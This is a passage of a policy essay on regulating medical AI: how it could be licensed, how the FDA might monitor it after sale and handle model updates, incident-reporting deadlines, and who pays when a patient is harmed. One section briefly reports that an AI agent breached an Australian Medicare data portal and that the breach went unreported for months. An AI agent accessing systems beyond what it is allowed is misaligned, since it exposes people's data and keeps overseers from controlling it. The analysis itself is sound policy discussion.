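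Public Citizen objects that software takes on no professional duties, and wants every diagnosis and prescription to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. Under the Cicero bill, a company holds the licence, owes the patient a duty of loyalty, and can lose the licence. The threat of suspension can make the owner more careful, though it has no direct effect on the software. But if nobody at the company knows why the model made a decision, the company cannot explain it as a doctor could.

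The American Medical Association says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be. Its governance framework of October 2026 uses the word "licensure" for AI, but according to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines the term as authorisation to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The association has an interest in protecting its members' work, but it has left room for AI to perform clinical functions if the evidence supports them, so it disagrees with Bressman less than the headline suggests.

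### A general licence or a list of tasks

An American medical licence is general, so a dermatologist may legally deliver babies, although no sensible hospital would allow it. None of the main proposals would give an AI a licence that broad.

| Proposal | What holds the licence | What the licence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI model | Named functions, for named patients, with a stated degree of independence |
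| Bergman and colleagues | An AI agent | A defined scope in one care setting |
| Cicero Institute | A company | Acts that fit the model's validated abilities and intended use |
| American Medical Association | An AI system | A defined clinical capacity |

The Cicero bill comes closest to a general licence, since it uses the term "universal practice authority". But its earlier text limits that authority to capabilities demonstrated by data the company submits. A licence under any of these licensing schemes would therefore certify a list of permitted tasks, and a company could not cite it as proof that its system is generally intelligent or equal to a doctor.

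The list could grow long. A board might one day license a system for "primary care of adults" if tests had covered that whole range, but even that licence would exclude children and surgery.

Patients may not know which conditions an AI's licence covers. The Cicero bill would require a fully autonomous service to tell patients that they are receiving care from "an Autonomous AI Provider licensed by [State]". Someone who reads that before asking about chest pain could reasonably assume that the licence covers it. The notice should therefore name the conditions the AI is licensed to treat.

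## Monitoring, withdrawal and liability after acceptance

A licence or clearance rests on how a system performed for the patients in its tests, but the patients, their infections and the system itself can all change afterwards. If a large employer offers the telehealth assistant to its staff, many new users may write in a second language. Patients may learn that calling a cough "worse every day" tends to produce a prescription. Bacteria may become resistant to one of the five antibiotics, making advice that was right in spring wrong by winter, even if the software hasn't changed. The company that owns the underlying model may also replace it.

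Acceptance therefore has to be revocable. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the American Medical Association (AMA) takes this view in its October 2026 framework, which holds that clinical authority should be "maintained through demonstrated performance". Device rules fit this idea imperfectly. Lenz explains that a design change obliges a maker to verify a released product again, whereas generative AI can get worse without one.

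### Watching a product in use

The FDA's nonbinding discussion paper suggests three kinds of monitoring, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In one, periodic re-benchmarking, the maker reruns its premarket tests and compares the results with limits set in advance. This takes few enough resources to do every night. Innolitics proposed nightly runs to the agency in 2024, using synthetic cases made to resemble each hospital's patients. But tests on a fixed set of cases cannot detect changes in the real patients.

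In sampled review, independent clinicians read what patients wrote and what the product answered. This is slow and expensive. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that long written answers need human evaluators, which makes continuous monitoring hard to automate. The FDA has asked whether other AI systems ("supervisory agents") could do some of the work. Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that someone would then have to evaluate those systems too.

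Drift detection means tracking statistics that should stay fairly steady, such as patients' ages or the share of patients sent for a same-day examination. If that share falls from 6% to 3% in a week, the patients may be healthier, or the assistant may have started missing emergencies. The maker can't tell which from the statistic alone, but can use it to decide what to investigate.

Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result has consequences that the company cannot negotiate away. Under Nolla's agreement with Utah, a serious adverse event brings back full prior review. A high error rate can also trigger stricter oversight. Suppose physicians review 200 of the telehealth assistant's prescriptions each month and normally find serious errors in about two, or 1%. The regulator could reinstate prior approval whenever they find six or more.

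| Errors that restore prior approval | False alarms if the rate is still 1% | Chance of noticing within a month that the rate has risen to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | About one every seven months | 96% |
| Six or more | About one every five years | 81% |

The lower trigger suits blood thinners, and the higher one suits acne creams. Both depend on reviewers noticing errors, and reviewers often miss them.

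Some failures never reach the reviewers. Ong and colleagues observe that nobody can reliably track use outside a product's approved purpose, and that clinicians report adverse events voluntarily, so reports are probably late and incomplete. If an AI scribe invents a penicillin allergy, later doctors may copy the error from note to note until nobody can tell where it came from. Patients may experience a fault as an extra visit or a confusing change of plan. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that reporting systems rarely capture such burdens, according to MedTech Dive.

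Downing was answering an earlier FDA request about monitoring. The request drew more than 100 comments, with little agreement on who should do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association said manufacturers should, because many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. The manufacturers' association AdvaMed said existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms". Another industry group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale.

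The hospitals have the better argument about who should run the tests, since one maker can run them for all its customers. But only hospitals and clinics know what happened to their patients afterwards, so they would have to send the maker that information. The argument about locked models is weak, because a locked model can still become wrong, as the assistant does when it recommends an antibiotic after bacteria have become resistant to it.

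### Following one model update

Suppose the developer of a foundation model replaces it overnight with a newer version, and the telehealth assistant runs on that model.

| Party | How it learns of the update | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It makes the change | Delay the update, reverse it, or keep the old version available |
| Product maker | Notice under its contract, or a shift in its own test results | Retest, stay on the old version while it can, or suspend the product |
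| Clinic or hospital | Notice from the maker, or complaints from staff | Restore prior approval or switch the product off locally |
| FDA | A submission or report from the maker | Review the change, or order a recall if serious harm is likely |
| Patient | Usually does not learn of it | Stop using the product |

The model's developer knows about an update first but may not know that a medical product depends on the old version's behaviour. The product's maker is responsible for the finished product, so it has to retest. An average score is not enough, because it can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version answered 950 of 1,000 stored cases correctly and the new one answers 960 correctly. The new version may have corrected 25 old mistakes and made 15 new ones. If eight of those 15 are missed emergencies, the maker should refuse the update.

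A device maker can refuse a model update only while the old version is still available. If the provider retires that version before the maker has tested the new one, the maker must either offer an untested product or withdraw it. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to check whether a model's provider may discontinue it, restrict its use in health care or cut off access. Hall Render recommends contracts that cover versions, notice of updates, audit rights and contingency plans. A start-up may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

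The FDA can stop a medical product that uses a general model, but it does not regulate the model merely because medical products use it. Patients have the least information. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked the agency to make companies tell patients about model updates.

### Change plans and master files

The FDA cleared an advance plan for changes to UpDoc, called a predetermined change control plan. In this kind of plan, the maker describes each change, how it will test it and what result counts as a pass, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, later changes within the plan need no new submission if the maker carries them out exactly as described. The Innolitics author told an FDA committee that the founding idea is "getting your tests pre-approved".

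These plans work well for changes the maker can foresee, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new camera. A maker cannot describe next year's foundation model, because its developer has not built it yet. The plan could set pass marks for any successor, but an evaluation written for the old model may miss the new one's faults. For example, if only the new model can order laboratory tests, the old evaluation would not cover whether it orders harmful ones.

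The FDA is considering a range of controls, from notes in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter. A sensible system would match the control to what the change could do to patients. The maker could simply record the correction of a spelling mistake in a menu. A successor model doing the same job could go through the change plan. If the assistant gained the power to order tests, the maker would need new authorisation.

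Device makers would find all this easier if they knew more about the models they use. The FDA has proposed that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential files, known as master files. These would help only in part, because a device maker could refer to a file without necessarily being able to read it. Developers could use the files to state whether audit logs exist and what notice they promise before an update. Hall Render stresses that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA already accepts master files for other device components, and Innolitics reports that FDA staff suggested one for a foundation model in 2024.

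The FDA concedes that developers have little reason to submit a file. Preparing one takes work, any known failures they admit could come up in a lawsuit, and because the file is confidential, they get little public credit for candour. Innolitics thinks developers could use disclosure to attract medical customers. That may persuade a smaller developer trying to win business, but it is less likely to persuade one whose model is already in high demand.

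The FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking for more testing when a product's model has no file, which would give device makers a reason to prefer developers that disclose. The cost would fall first on small makers that cannot switch models, so the FDA might begin with one item in the file, the developer's promise of advance notice before an update. Makers need that item most when a model is updated, and it reveals no trade secrets.

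### Less proof before sale, more afterwards

The FDA has asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics, which has argued for this trade since 2024, calls the question the most important in the FDA's paper. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch. The company must pay for the study before earning anything, and some companies run out of money first. Monitoring covers every later version and the patients it is used on, and it can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. On this argument, the FDA would end up with more evidence than it gets now, and patients would get useful products sooner.

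Innolitics sells the engineering and regulatory work that such monitoring needs, but that does not make its argument wrong. A two-year study is poor value if the developer replaces the model after six months. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

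The main objection is that patients carry the risk while the company gathers the proof. People in a trial have agreed to take part, and someone outside the company can stop the trial. Customers may think the FDA has already finished checking, and many more of them are exposed. Suppose a product has an undiscovered fault that seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 people would harm about three. If the company instead sells the product to 100,000 people a month, and it takes three months of monitoring to find the fault and stop the harm, about 300 people will be harmed. If the FDA caps sales at 5,000 people a month, detection might take six months because fewer cases come in, but only about 30 people would be harmed.

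Monitoring also lacks a comparison group. It can show that 2.2% of patients got worse, but not whether 2% would have done so anyway. In Kenya the researchers could study that question only because they had assigned clinical officers at random. A maker could keep some of this advantage by introducing its product at clinics in random order, so that the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison.

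The exchange would also shift the burden of proof from the maker to the FDA unless the authorisation expired. Before sale, the maker has to show that the product is safe. Once the product is on the market without a time limit, the FDA has to build a case for removing it, against a company with revenue to defend and patients who depend on the product. If the authorisation lapsed after 18 months unless the maker had supplied the promised evidence, the burden would stay on the maker. With a cap on numbers as well, the exchange would be reasonable for products whose errors clinicians can catch or reverse, but much harder to justify for a product that starts stroke treatment on its own.

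Lenz thinks that monitoring of this kind may need new legal powers. The PATIENT AI Act, a draft bill that Senator Bill Cassidy released in October 2026, could be used to create them. It includes a pilot to modernise the monitoring of software devices after sale. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) notes that Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so somebody else would have to take up the bill.

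### Why incident reports need deadlines

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

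A delay of that length would matter far more if the agent had been treating patients. Suppose a model update causes the telehealth assistant to miss one emergency in every 1,000 patients, and 10,000 people use it each week. The assistant will have missed about 20 emergencies if the developer warns others after 15 days, and about 130 if the developer waits three months.

Medical device makers already have deadlines for reporting incidents. American rules generally allow 30 days from the time a maker learns of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, and five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. The EU's Medical Device Regulation allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. These deadlines do not normally bind a company that supplies only a general model. The EU's AI Act does require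 developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but that phrase is open to interpretation.

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Regulators therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. They could also ask for two reports, a short notice within days and a full account once the company has investigated. Developers can fairly object that early facts are often wrong, but the first notice would need to state only what happened, which version was involved and whether it is still running. Hospitals could then decide for themselves whether to switch it off.

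### Who pays when a patient is harmed

The maker has to prove that its product is safe before approval, but after an injury, American law usually requires the patient to prove that somebody is to blame. Suppose a woman with a kidney infection texts the telehealth assistant, is told to rest and ends up in intensive care. She could sue four parties.

| Defendant | What she would usually have to show | Likely defence |
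|---|---|---|
| Supervising physician | Care below the standard of a reasonable physician, which caused the injury | The physician never saw the message, or had good reason to trust the product |
| Clinic or hospital | Negligence by its staff, or in choosing and monitoring the product | It relied on the maker's evidence |
| Product maker | A defect in the design or warnings, which caused the injury | A clinician should have caught the error |
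| Model developer | A defect in the model itself, which caused the injury | The model was for general use, and the maker configured it |

Each defendant can blame another, and most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in company logs. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, argues from a physician's point of view that clinicians end up bearing the liability. Most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when software only advises, according to Iong (2026) in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. If accurate AI becomes part of ordinary care, physicians could also be negligent for ignoring it.

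The AMA wants to change this. In an October brief, it warned that physicians could be blamed even when they cannot properly oversee or overrule a system, Mintz reports. In November, it adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. In the same policy, the AMA seeks protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation.

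The first demand is fair where the physician had no real chance to find the fault. The second could leave a patient with nobody to sue. If the software correctly warns of a bleed and the physician dismisses the warning, the patient cannot recover damages from the maker because the product has no defect, and a law that protected the physician completely would prevent her from suing the physician too. It would be safer to protect only physicians who had a sound clinical reason for disagreeing with the software.

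Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for clinical AI.

How a product reached the market can also decide the case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that its design or labelling was unsafe. Devices cleared through a 510(k) generally lack this protection. A broad AI doctor might well need premarket approval. If the FDA granted it on weaker evidence in exchange for monitoring, patients could bear more risk and have less right to compensation. Congress could preserve patients' claims until the maker supplied the missing evidence.

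### Moving liability to developers as autonomy rises

Iong proposes that clinicians remain responsible while AI assists them, and that companies and institutions take on more of the liability, backed by insurance, as the AI acts more independently. The reasoning is that liability should encourage care from whoever can prevent the harm. A physician can prevent some errors by reading every prescription, but almost none when the software issues prescriptions alone under the physician's name.

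The AMA's framework similarly assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. For the overnight update, the model developer should pay if it broke a promise to give notice. The product maker should pay if it had notice but did not retest, and the clinic should pay if it kept the product running after a warning. If everyone behaved reasonably and the patient was still injured, it is unclear who should pay under these tests.

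Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable care. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for applying this rule to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would also make the companies involved jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. A harmed patient would then not have to work out which company's mistake caused an answer that none of them can fully explain.

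But strict liability can discourage a safer product. Suppose physicians seriously harm 20 patients in 10,000, five of them through negligence, while an autonomous system harms ten. The physicians or their insurers pay five patients, and the system's developer pays all ten. Payments double even though injuries fall by half. Model developers might then forbid medical use, and patients would go back to asking a general chatbot.

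Supporters can reply that ten injured patients get compensation instead of five, and that a large developer can spread the cost over millions of users. Both points are sound, but the developer will raise its price or leave the market if its human competitors do not face the same rule. Lawmakers could reduce this effect with compulsory insurance and a fixed scale of payments, which would make the cost predictable.

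Some scholars have suggested giving an autonomous AI legal personality so that patients could sue the system. Iong reports that no jurisdiction has fully adopted the idea, and objects that it could help the people behind the system escape responsibility. Any compensation would still have to come from those people or their insurers.

### When European courts presume a defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a patient need not prove negligence, but she must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one wrong answer does not automatically prove a defect.

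Patients seldom have the evidence for this, and the directive helps them in stages. If the woman with the kidney infection lived in France and presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
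- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The AI Act's duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so until then a patient would have to rely on a breach of other rules, such as those in the Medical Device Regulation.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For software that misses urgent infections, such damage would include the spread of an untreated infection.

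A further rule applies if, after disclosure, the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal role, particularly because the product is technically complex. She then has to show only that whichever she cannot prove is likely, and the court must presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her infection had already spread before she sent her first message.

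Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if a software update within its control caused the defect. An update by another company counts as within the maker's control if the maker consented to it. A maker whose contract lets a developer change the model at any time has arguably consented to every change. The developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the patient can then claim the full amount from either company.

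National law still governs negligence claims against physicians and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. A patient injured by both an AI product and a careless physician may therefore get help with the burden of proof only in the claim against the company.
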